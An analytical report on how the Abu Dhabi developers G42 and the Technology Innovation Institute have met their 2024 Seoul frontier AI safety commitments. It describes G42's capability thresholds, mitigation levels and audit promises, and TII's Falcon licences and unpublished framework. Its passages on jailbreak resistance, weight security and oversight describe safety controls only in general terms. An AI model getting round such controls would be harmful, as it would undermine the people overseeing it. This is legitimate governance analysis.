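# G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute under the Seoul AI Safety Commitments

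## What the two developers signed in Seoul, and who leads them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges by AI developers. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The sixteen initial signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and two organisations from Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE): G42, a technology group, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will measure and respond to severe risks from its models, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

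G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025. By December, twelve companies had published one, including G42 but not TII, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced models. TII's absence is a little surprising, since the two bodies share a city, a signing date and, to a large extent, the officials above them.

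### The text of the commitments

The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, sets out the pledges in eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Most of the substance is in the first outcome, on managing risk. A signatory must assess the risks of its models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must then set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It must explain how it chose these thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close each model comes. It may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting of use, as long as it is possible to tell whether the threshold has been breached.

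Next, the signatory must describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who obtains them can run and alter the model). Under Paragraph IV, if a model reaches a threshold anyway, the developer may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

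That last promise is the strongest in the document, but its force depends on the developer, which sets the thresholds, tests its own model against them and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. When setting the thresholds, it should consider the views of "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but none of them has a veto. If a developer never publishes a threshold, outsiders have nothing specific to hold it to.

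The second outcome, a single paragraph, covers accountability inside the organisation. Signatories must assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five paragraphs. G42 gave this work to an internal Frontier AI Governance Board, which is separate from its board of directors. The third outcome covers transparency. Developers should report publicly on how they carry out the pledges, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold on those grounds with trusted actors such as their home governments. They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks and in checking that the developer follows its framework. The words "if at all" allow a signatory to satisfy the paragraph by reporting that no outsider takes part. The commitments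 do not require an external audit, in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its own framework.

The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices alongside the eight paragraphs. It includes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm) by staff and outsiders, rewards for third parties who report flaws, tools that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what models can and cannot do.

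The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can perform many kinds of task and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. No one is assigned to decide which models qualify. A developer whose best model trails the leaders could therefore argue that the duties of assessment and restraint do not yet apply to it, and for a smaller laboratory that argument has some merit. The argument is weaker against the duty to publish, because the organisations accepted that duty by name and the text makes no exception for a signatory without a frontier model at the time.

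Publication is also the only duty with a deadline. The frameworks were due "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", and a developer that later changes its approach has to announce the change and give its reasons. On 7 February 2025, just before the deadline, the British government added new names to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

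The commitments are voluntary and contain no penalty for a signatory that misses the date or ignores its own thresholds. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, quoted two critics. Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni said, "I didn't see any mention of consequences." Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to companies deciding for themselves what is safe, and wanted regulation with "some teeth". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement in a statement carried in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. In the same release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the best case for a pledge without sanctions, which is that it would help the public judge whether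 individual companies are doing enough. The public can only do so if the companies publish information about what they are doing.

The developers' pledges are separate from the declarations that the UAE has signed as a state. These include the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 and the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes the Bletchley Declaration as a non-binding communique, and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Declaration targets the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. A government's signature on any of these does not fulfil a developer's own promise to publish.

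### G42

G42 is an AI and cloud computing company. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, a month before the summit (Stickings, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*). G42 had earlier said that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware makers because American officials thought it too close to the Chinese government. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024). The same report mentions spying allegations over G42's ties to a phone app identified as spyware, as well as claims that the company could have secretly gathered Americans' genetic material for the Chinese government.

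Microsoft is a minority shareholder in G42. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, also invested and transferred two of its companies to G42, the cloud and cybersecurity business Injazat and the data-centre operator Khazna. Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42* reports that Mubadala did not disclose the size of its stake. The American investment firm Silver Lake also bought a stake, and its co-chief executive, Egon Durban, joined G42's board. These announcements give more information about who sits on the board than about how much of the company each shareholder owns.

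G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and, according to the Associated Press report, the UAE's national security adviser. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists the other participants in the year-end meeting for 2025 as Durban, Peng Xiao, Martin Edelman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and two senior Abu Dhabi officials, Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Jassem Al Zaabi. Al Mubarak also runs Mubadala, according to Silver Lake, and Al Zaabi chairs the emirate's Department of Finance. G42 has private American shareholders, and its chairman holds one of the most senior security posts in the state.

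The same notice mentions a Microsoft investment of $15.2 billion, ten times the 2024 figure. It links the money to AI and cloud infrastructure in the UAE, so the sum isn't evidence that Microsoft bought a larger share in G42. It also reports that G42 will expand its "safety frameworks" and its deployment of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in healthcare, finance and government services.

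Peng Xiao runs G42 day to day. He is responsible for the group's business and investment strategies, according to *Peng Xiao*, a profile by Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, whose board he chairs. In public he talks mostly about growth. At the 2025 board meeting he spoke of "laying the foundations of a new intelligence economy". He was still group chief executive on 26 October 2026, when he appeared at the Dubai AI Festival. There he said the UAE could come to export intelligence instead of energy, according to *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026).

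When G42 signed the Seoul commitments, its spokesman was Kiril Evtimov, the group's chief technology officer, not Peng Xiao. In a statement included in the British government's release, Evtimov said that G42 was "committing to rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". The wording is general, but it addresses the central duty in the commitments.

### The Technology Innovation Institute

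TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), a public authority that sets Abu Dhabi's technological priorities. When ATRC was created, The National's *UAE President establishes Advanced Technology Research Council* reported that it answers to the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's government. TII began work in November 2020, and by May 2024 it had ten research centres and more than 1,100 scientists and researchers. One centre covers AI and digital science, and the others work on subjects such as cryptography, directed energy, propulsion and biotechnology. Most outsiders know TII as the maker of the Falcon language models.

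Faisal Al Bannai has been ATRC's secretary general since 2020, according to the Technology Innovation Institute's *Mohamed bin Zayed appoints ATRC's Secretary General*. He also advises the UAE's president on strategic research, and Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* identifies him as chair of the state defence group EDGE. Abu Dhabi's Crown Prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, chairs ATRC's board. He chaired its meeting on 26 February 2025, a little over two weeks after the Paris summit, according to Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2025). He also chairs the Executive Council, to which ATRC reports.

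Technology Innovation Institute (2021) announced Ray O. Johnson, a former chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, as TII's first chief executive on 1 August 2021. Technology Innovation Institute (2024) announced Najwa Aaraj as his successor on 21 May 2024. Stickings also named Aaraj as chief executive that month, and she was still in office on 1 June 2026, the date of Business Today Middle East's *Dr. Najwa Aaraj, CEO, Technology Innovation Institute (TII)* (2026). A later article than Stickings's, Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, gives the title to Johnson. Computer Weekly may have reused an old quotation or job title, and nothing in the article suggests that Johnson returned.

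TII announced Aaraj's appointment on the day of the signing, and she spoke for the institute in Seoul that same day. Johnson was presumably still in charge while TII was deciding whether to join. Aaraj is a cryptographer with a doctorate from Princeton. Before TII she was a senior vice president at DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the UAE, and Technology Innovation Institute's *Dr. Najwa Aaraj* lists earlier research posts at IBM and Intel. Within TII she had been chief researcher for cryptography and for autonomous robotics.

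In her statement, which the British government published beside Evtimov's, Aaraj said that "we must keep trustworthiness and safety at the core of the technology's development". She described TII as a firm believer in secure AI, "committed to open source its large language models", and said she looked forward to discussing a "roadmap for AI" with the other developers. Unlike Evtimov, she did not mention a safety framework, but the omission may mean little because both statements were short courtesies for a press release.

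Her remark on open source is more relevant to the commitments. Signatories agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which does not forbid them to release weights for anyone to download. But TII cannot recall a Falcon model once people have copied it, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards later or switch the model off. An open-weight developer therefore has to do nearly all the work described in paragraphs I to IV before release, which if anything makes a published threshold more useful.

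### Where the two chains of command meet

G42 is a company with foreign investors, and TII belongs to a public research authority, ATRC. The two have no formal connection, but leaders of G42 and ATRC sit together on the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which Abu Dhabi set up in January 2024 to make and carry out its policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, chairs the council, and ATRC's chairman, Sheikh Khaled, is vice chairman. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law* lists Al Bannai and Peng Xiao among the founding members. All four men kept their places when the president reconstituted the council in October 2025, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025). Al Mubarak, the council's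 secretary general since then, sits on G42's board and also attended the ATRC board meeting described in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2024).

Al Bannai and Peng Xiao both attended a council meeting at which members heard updates on ATRC's projects, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In the presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed*.

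This overlap weakens one of the few outside checks in the Seoul commitments. Under the commitments, home governments are meant to advise on thresholds and receive whatever developers withhold from the public. A developer's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. G42's chairman is also its home government's national security adviser. The Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi chairs TII's parent body, and a presidential adviser runs it. Confidential reports to such a government may well be thorough, but they would hardly count as independent scrutiny, so more depends on what the two developers publish.

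The overlap also makes it hard to attribute TII's absence from METR's list to unfamiliarity with the task. From February 2025, the head of TII's parent body sat on a council with the chief executive of a company that had already written a framework.

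## How G42's safety framework works

G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework covers the risks that a model could help with biological weapons or automate hacking. G42 tests its models for both and compares the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Each threshold has a required level on each of two four-step scales. The Deployment Mitigation Levels (DMLs) cover safeguards against misuse of a deployed model, and the Security Mitigation Levels (SMLs) cover protections against theft of model weights and sensitive data.

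### Testing a model

G42 lets some models skip most of the testing. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant open-source benchmarks than another developer's model that is "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is too. This is sensible for a developer some way behind the leaders, since a model that does worse than one below the threshold is unlikely to be dangerous. The exemption will apply less often as G42's models improve, because fewer outside models will be both stronger than G42's and clearly below the threshold. But G42 does not specify who must have evaluated the outside model, or which benchmarks count as relevant.

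Other models go through preliminary evaluations. G42 gives language models public biology tests such as LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills, and WMDP-Bio, which uses multiple-choice questions as an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge. It also checks how well models trained on DNA, proteins or chemical molecules predict complex biological interactions. To test hacking ability, it uses Cybench, a set of security exercises, and eyeballvul, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software.

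If these results cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 runs in-depth evaluations. It compares a language model's answers about biological weapons with those of experts, and checks whether specialised biology models can help design harmful substances. In the most demanding test listed, people attempt realistic but safe laboratory work, some with a language model's help and some without. G42 introduces this test with the words "more ambitiously", so it is presumably optional. To test hacking ability, evaluators check whether the model can break into secured targets in a safe environment.

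During the in-depth tests, G42 tries to bring out a model's full ability with careful prompting, further training and access to tools, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for an inability. It may also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. G42 works on one such model, the Arabic language model Jais.

A model crosses the biological threshold by "enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience in developing a biological weapon", for instance through detailed advice, or by "facilitating the design of novel biological weapons with substantially greater potential for damage". It crosses the cyber threshold by "automating powerful cyber offensive operations", against secured or unsecured targets, "in a way that could cause critical damage".

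The phrase about introductory biology experience is fairly concrete, and the laboratory experiment would test it almost directly. "Critical damage" is much vaguer. G42 has also not set a score on any test that would count as crossing a threshold, so two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the same results require the stronger safeguards.

### The risks left for later

G42's first list of dangers also included autonomous operations in specialised fields. G42 then narrowed the list with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They ranked capabilities by potential impact and by how feasible they were to measure and monitor. G42 left autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions. It describes the first as unsupervised decisions "with critical implications", particularly in healthcare or defence, and the second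 as large-scale influence over people's behaviour or decisions.

G42 doesn't explain how either capability fared on the two criteria. Measurement was probably the main obstacle, since it is easier to build a benchmark for hacking than for mass persuasion. G42 plans to reconsider the list at its regular reviews, taking into account near misses, advice from outside experts and changes in industry standards.

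G42's framework has no capability threshold for autonomous decision-making, but the company's publicity is inconsistent about this. The announcement in Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) describes "clear capability thresholds" for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making, and G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) repeats the claim. A summary on G42's website correctly lists autonomy among "potential future additions".

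The omission of a threshold for automated AI research looks more serious now than in February 2025. In December 2026 Peng Xiao said that AI models were designing their successors without human intervention and that human oversight was therefore more vital than ever, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *G42 Üst Yöneticisi Xiao*. Such a threshold would address that concern, which G42's description of autonomous operation, with its examples from healthcare and defence, does not obviously cover.

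### The four levels of safeguards

| Level | Deployment (DML) | Security (SML) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For models with minimal hazardous capabilities. G42 requires no special safeguards, but may publish a model card (a summary of intended uses and test results), open a channel for reporting harm and train staff in information security. | For models with minimal hazardous capabilities. G42 requires no special measures and "may choose to open-source models". |
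| 2 | Even a determined attacker should be unable to reliably get advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to automate powerful cyberattacks. Filters check inputs and outputs in real time, and G42 reviews stored conversations for anomalies. It also tests robustness regularly and releases new frontier models in phases. | A malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. G42 restricts access by role and location, isolates the systems that hold the weights and simulates attacks. Internal teams and outside experts carry out red-teaming. |
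| 3 | The model should withstand sophisticated jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safeguards) and other misuse. G42 adds real-time anomaly detection, encrypted data handling and red-teaming, with subject experts where needed. Release is again in phases. | Security should withstand concerted attempts, with state support, to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets. G42 adds approval by several people for sensitive operations, encryption of weights in storage and transit, and regular changes of encryption keys. |
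| 4 | The model should withstand concerted attempts at misuse with state support. G42 has yet to define the measures. | Security should withstand concerted attempts, with state support, to steal weights. G42 has yet to define the measures. |

A model that crosses either threshold needs DML 2 and SML 2. G42 promises to write a more advanced threshold at that point, with stronger requirements such as DML 3 and SML 3. Until then, the framework sets no level of danger at which G42 must use level 3 or 4, so in practice it requires only one step up from ordinary safeguards.

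The sketch is rough in places. The security goals for levels 3 and 4 are nearly identical, and level 3 is if anything broader because it includes algorithmic secrets. DML 2 is supposed to block advice on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, yet only a biological or cyber result triggers it. G42 will define the level 4 measures once a model needs level 3. Not designing defences years ahead against attacks that nobody can yet describe is reasonable, but the plan works only if G42 has enough time to write and install the new measures before a model needs level 4.

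### A model that crosses the biological threshold

Suppose G42 trains a language model and the public biology tests can't rule out a dangerous ability. G42 then runs the laboratory experiment, and beginners who have the model's help do far better than those who don't. G42 concludes that the model could help a novice develop a biological weapon, so the model needs DML 2 and SML 2.

G42 promises to have both levels in place before a model reaches the threshold, so it needs to know in advance when a model is getting close. It evaluates models throughout their life to check for this, but the framework sets no safety margin, such as a lower score at which work on the safeguards must begin.

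If SML 2 is not ready, G42 must pause further development of the model's capabilities. If DML 2 is not ready, it must restrict deployment but may continue training. This difference makes sense as long as the weights are secure, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they can't reach. G42 states that its deployment safeguards assume a secure development environment. However, "restricted" is vague and could mean no release at all or release to a few chosen customers.

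If both levels are ready, G42 stores the weights on isolated systems, limits who can reach them and from where, and filters conversations for requests about weapons. It begins with a small group of trusted users and moves to full deployment "only after exhaustive risk assessments". The framework does not define a trusted user or an exhaustive assessment. G42 may ask outside experts to comment on its tests before the deployment decision, but only "as deemed appropriate".

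Under the framework, the Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the process and reviews risk assessments and escalation decisions, but no single named official has the final decision on release. According to the transparency report, a committee with much the same remit as the Board evaluates and approves frontier uses, and a model needs sign-off before it goes live. If the committee finds the risk too high and the developers can't reduce it, the project stops. However, G42 also makes its Responsible AI team responsible for "signing off on projects". Perhaps a release needs both approvals, but it isn't clear whose view would prevail if they disagreed.

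The safeguards fit a chatbot better than a specialised biology model. A filter can recognise a question about making a pathogen, but it would have more trouble judging whether a protein sequence is harmful. G42 acknowledges that there is less research on the risks of these biological design tools and calls it "critical" to develop measures for them, but it doesn't yet list any.

### The Governance Board and outside checks

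G42's press release names four members of the Governance Board. Andrew Jackson, the company's chief responsible AI officer, leads it, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). The others are Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, Adele O'Herlihy, who heads its responsible AI work, and Alexander Trafton, who heads technology risk. All four hold posts inside the company, so the Governance Board has no outside member. Edelman also sits on G42's board of directors, as Abu Dhabi Media Office reported.

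G42 must write up detailed evaluation results for its most advanced models at least once every six months. The reports go to the Governance Board and the Executive Leadership Committee, a group of senior managers that also approves changes to the framework. G42 promises to publish an annual transparency report and an up-to-date copy of the framework with sensitive material removed, and it will share more detail with the UAE government. It does not promise to publish the evaluation reports.

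The framework calls for an incident response plan that combines automated detection with human review. G42 may cut off internal access to a model, external access or both, and should share non-sensitive information with government bodies. Employees can report breaches anonymously. The transparency report identifies a hotline for this, G42 Voice, which is run by an outside company and also open to partners. In October 2025, G42 was still implementing its wider procedures for reporting AI incidents.

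G42 also promises annual internal and external audits to verify that it follows its own framework, and a separate annual external review to judge whether the framework is good enough. The distinction is useful because a company can comply fully with a weak framework. The external audit is the more unusual promise, and it goes beyond anything in the Seoul commitments.

Before publication, METR and SaferAI helped refine the framework's list of dangers and gave advice that shaped its governance and risk measures, according to Aletihad. SaferAI also helped write it. Such help is valuable to a company new to this work, but it means neither group is a fully independent judge of the framework. Their work on the draft was also not an audit of whether G42 follows it.

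G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. In the first six months, it would set up governance and basic security and define dangerous capabilities. In months six to twelve, it would expand operational safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. After the first year, it would move to continuous improvement and work more with outsiders. Counting from publication, the first phase ended in August 2025 and the second in February 2026.

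### What G42 has delivered

G42 published its transparency report on 7 October 2025, according to G42's *Publications*, four months before the first year was up. The report mostly covers general responsible AI topics, such as principles, training, procurement and committees. It includes some figures, such as the 92% of full-time employees who had completed basic training in AI risks and ethics. It does not include a threshold result for any G42 model, or state whether G42 had put any model through the biological and cyber evaluations. The report is useful evidence that the company has built an administrative structure, but it provides almost no evidence about how dangerous G42's models are.

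The structure had changed by then. The February announcement described a Frontier AI Governance Board, but the report describes a committee for frontier models and sensitive uses, gives it two slightly different names, and lists no members. The report assigns the Board's former duties to this committee, so the Board seems more likely to have been merged or renamed than abolished. It is unclear whether its original four members still serve. A new Responsible AI Executive Council sits at the top of the system. G42 described it as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had barely begun work two months after the end of the first phase.

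G42's first external audit was due by February 2026, but no public record of one has come to light. G42's transparency report still referred to audits in the future tense, and the company's list of publications that February had no audit report. TechIntelPro's *G42 partners with Credo AI to advance responsible AI* reported that G42 signed an agreement with Credo AI, an AI governance firm, that month during the India AI Impact Summit. Mid-East.Info's version of the announcement describes G42's safety work and mentions the framework and the transparency report, but no audit. G42 never promised to publish the auditor's findings, so an audit may have taken place in private, which the company could confirm by naming the auditor and the date.

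No revised framework has come to light. METR's survey lists G42's document without a version number, but lists Google DeepMind's as version 3.0. G42 announced a separate "assurance framework" in 2026. It is meant to verify the location and control of advanced chips under American export rules, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*.

G42's most promising step towards public evidence was the X-Risks Leaderboard, which it launched alongside the safety framework. Aletihad described it as an open platform that measures the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, using safety tests from Inception, a G42 company. Published scores would let outsiders compare G42's models with others on roughly the dangers the framework covers, plus chemistry, but public results are hard to find. In the evaluation section of its transparency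 report, G42 highlighted two other leaderboards, MEDIC for medical language models and AraGen for Arabic text. MEDIC covers clinical safety and AraGen includes a score for harmlessness, but neither tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Open models and the framework

On 27 July 2026 G42 announced that it was joining the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chip company Nvidia that promotes open models as tools for cyber defence. According to The National (2026), Peng Xiao wrote that "Frontier open models are an essential part of that future", alongside closed ones. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists G42 among dozens of members. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) explains that the alliance aims to make open models and weights safer to build and deploy.

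This is hard to reconcile with G42's own rules. The framework mentions open-sourcing only at SML 1, the level for models with minimal hazardous capabilities. At SML 2, G42 must keep the weights behind access controls, so the public could not download them. The filters and phased release of DML 2 would also be of little use, since people who run a model on their own computers can remove the filters. Frontier models are by definition among the most capable available, so they are among the most likely to cross a threshold.

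G42 has broken no promise by joining the Open Secure AI Alliance, because joining is not the same as releasing a dangerous model. The alliance wants openness combined with "strong safeguards" and "rigorous evaluation", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. But under its February 2025 framework, G42 would have to conclude that a frontier model was below both the biological and cyber thresholds before releasing the weights. Publishing the test results behind that conclusion would be especially valuable because G42, like TII with Falcon, could not undo the release.

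## What the Technology Innovation Institute has published on safety

TII does not appear to have published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six signatories without one: TII, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The index names the same twelve publishers of frameworks as METR's December 2025 survey. It separately notes related publications by IBM (a summary of existing practices) and Samsung (a framework for on-device AI), but none by TII.

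No later framework from TII, or explanation for the lack of one, had been found by 6 December 2026, almost twenty-two months after the deadline. A document in Arabic or on ATRC's website could have been missed, though a framework that hard to find would do little to inform the public.

TII does publish rules for people who use its Falcon models, and it works on technical standards for AI. To judge whether any of this could stand in for a framework, it helps to know what frameworks usually contain. METR found nine common elements:

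- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests that bring out a model's full ability
- a schedule for testing
- accountability
- a process for updates

G42's framework has all nine. Several others don't, and only seven of the twelve include a commitment to bring out a model's full ability, so a TII document could count even if it lacked some of the nine.

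### The Falcon models

TII came closest to the leading AI developers in 2023. That year, according to the article *Falcon Ascends*, Falcon narrowly beat Meta's LLaMA to the top of a leaderboard for open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement credits both Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B with a top ranking. The numbers give the models' sizes in billions of parameters, or weights.

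| Model | Date | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 2023 | 40 billion | Royalties on commercial use at first, then the free Apache 2.0 licence |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | TII licence, with separate permission needed to offer the model as a hosted service |
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 billion | Royalty-free TII licence with a use policy |
| Falcon Mamba | August 2024 | 7 billion | TII licence with a use policy |
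| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1 to 10 billion | TII licence with a use policy |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 0.5 to 34 billion | TII licence |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7 billion | Open release on Hugging Face |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 billion | Access through TII's Falcon Chat; no licence in the launch report |

The largest Falcon-H1 model has less than a fifth of Falcon 180B's parameters, based on the Falcon-H1 sizes in Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM*. TII chose to build smaller models. Its chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, described efficiency rather than scale as a deliberate priority for Falcon-H1R in TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI*.

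Falcon-H1R is the latest general-purpose model in the family. No test of it against the leading models of late 2026 has come to light, but a seven-billion-parameter model released in January is very unlikely to match them. Falcon-Emirati is newer and more specialised. It scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of Emirati dialect, heritage and poetry, and beat every open Arabic and multilingual model in the comparison, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). That score is almost no evidence about dangerous abilities, and Al Bayan's report doesn't mention any safety testing.

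### The rules for Falcon's users

TII's early licence terms were mostly about money. The first Falcon licence, which TII (2023) issued that May, required royalties from commercial users. The later licences rely on an acceptable use policy. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 prohibits users from breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiably false information to harm others, or defaming and harassing people.

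Building a biological weapon would break the first rule in most countries and probably the second. However, the policy doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, and it contains no thresholds or tests. It regulates what users do with Falcon but doesn't commit TII to finding out what Falcon can do, as a safety framework would. The Seoul commitments had no visible effect on the policy, since the same four prohibitions had already appeared in TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) for Falcon 180B, eight months before the summit.

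Under TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) for Falcon 2, anyone who passes the model on must bind the next user to the same policy. Users must also follow the policy's latest version, so TII can tighten the rules after release. But TII supplies the model "as is", and users alone are responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. TII cannot see a breach if someone runs Falcon on a private computer.

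The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes the policy as promoting responsible use of AI. That is fair, but among METR's nine elements the policy is at most a weak deployment safeguard. Safety notes in a technical report or model card, however thorough, could not replace a framework because they describe one finished model. A framework also covers models the developer has yet to build and sets the conditions under which it would stop building them.

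### Research and standards

Computer Weekly reports that TII's work spans "AI safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks", but does not name any specific documents. The best-documented part of this work is cryptographic.

On 23 June 2026 the American company OPAQUE announced OPAQUE 3.0, a platform that produces cryptographic proof of how an AI system has behaved. TII is a founding partner of the open standard behind it. According to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي" شريك مؤسس في تطوير معيار جديد للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the platform enforces rules on each of the system's actions at the hardware level and keeps a tamper-resistant log that regulators, auditors and customers can check independently. TII contributed post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to protect the records against future quantum computers.

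MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance* describes the standard's aim as letting outsiders verify that "governance policies are being enforced", though someone still has to write those policies. For example, if a hospital lets an AI agent read patient files but forbids it from sending them elsewhere, an auditor could use the log to confirm that the system enforced the ban. The log would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, which requires a separate test.

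In August OPAQUE contributed the TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) standard to the Linux Foundation (2026), which will govern it independently of any one vendor. TRACE is probably the June standard or one closely related to it. AMD, Intel and Microsoft also worked on it. TII (2026) announced that it would help write the specification and provide a reference environment for "sovereign AI deployment", meaning AI that a country runs under its own control.

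This work is serious and could support at least two of METR's elements, accountability and the security of model weights. TII also has a commercial interest in it. Aaraj called TII "both an investor and a partner" in OPAQUE, according to Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation*, and TII (2026) reported that OPAQUE bought AI cryptography that TII had developed.

At the June launch, Aaraj argued that countries should be able to verify how AI systems are governed instead of relying on trust alone. Outsiders cannot yet verify how TII decides which of its own models are safe to release, because TII has not published its process. TII could seek advice from G42, with which it already has ties. Telecompaper's *Core42 and TII partner on sovereign cloud and AI security* (2026) reports that TII signed a cybersecurity agreement in 2026 with Core42, a G42 company.

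### Whether the commitments cover Falcon

TII could argue that the commitments never applied to Falcon. The commitments define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models, and in the AGORA text every reference to models or systems concerns "frontier AI models or systems only". Signatories publish a framework to demonstrate that they develop such models responsibly, so on this reading a developer with no frontier model would not need to publish one.

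Other official documents take a similarly narrow approach. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offers guidance to "a very small number of AI organisations". It describes responsible capability scaling, the practice of tying safeguards to a model's abilities, as "not designed for lower capability or non-frontier AI systems". The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties concerning systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The reason given was much the same, that these risks are specific to models that match or exceed the most advanced. Neither document interprets the Seoul text, but together they make the narrow reading look like a normal regulatory choice rather than just an excuse.

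But TII's position at the time of signing counts against it. The Falcon 2 licence dates from May 2024, the month of the summit, so TII's newest model then had only 11 billion parameters. TII accepted the February 2025 deadline anyway, and Aaraj expressed no reservation about scope in the UK government release. If TII later decided it was no longer aiming for the frontier, it could have published a short notice saying so.

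The narrow reading also overlooks that a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming less dangerous. METR's survey cites OpenAI's finding that some of its models, before safeguards, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A small developer's model that reaches the same level two years later may be far behind the frontier and still just as useful to a novice. A low parameter count isn't enough to rule this out. Hacid himself has argued that test-time reasoning, in which a model does more computation before it answers, lets smaller models compete with much larger ones.

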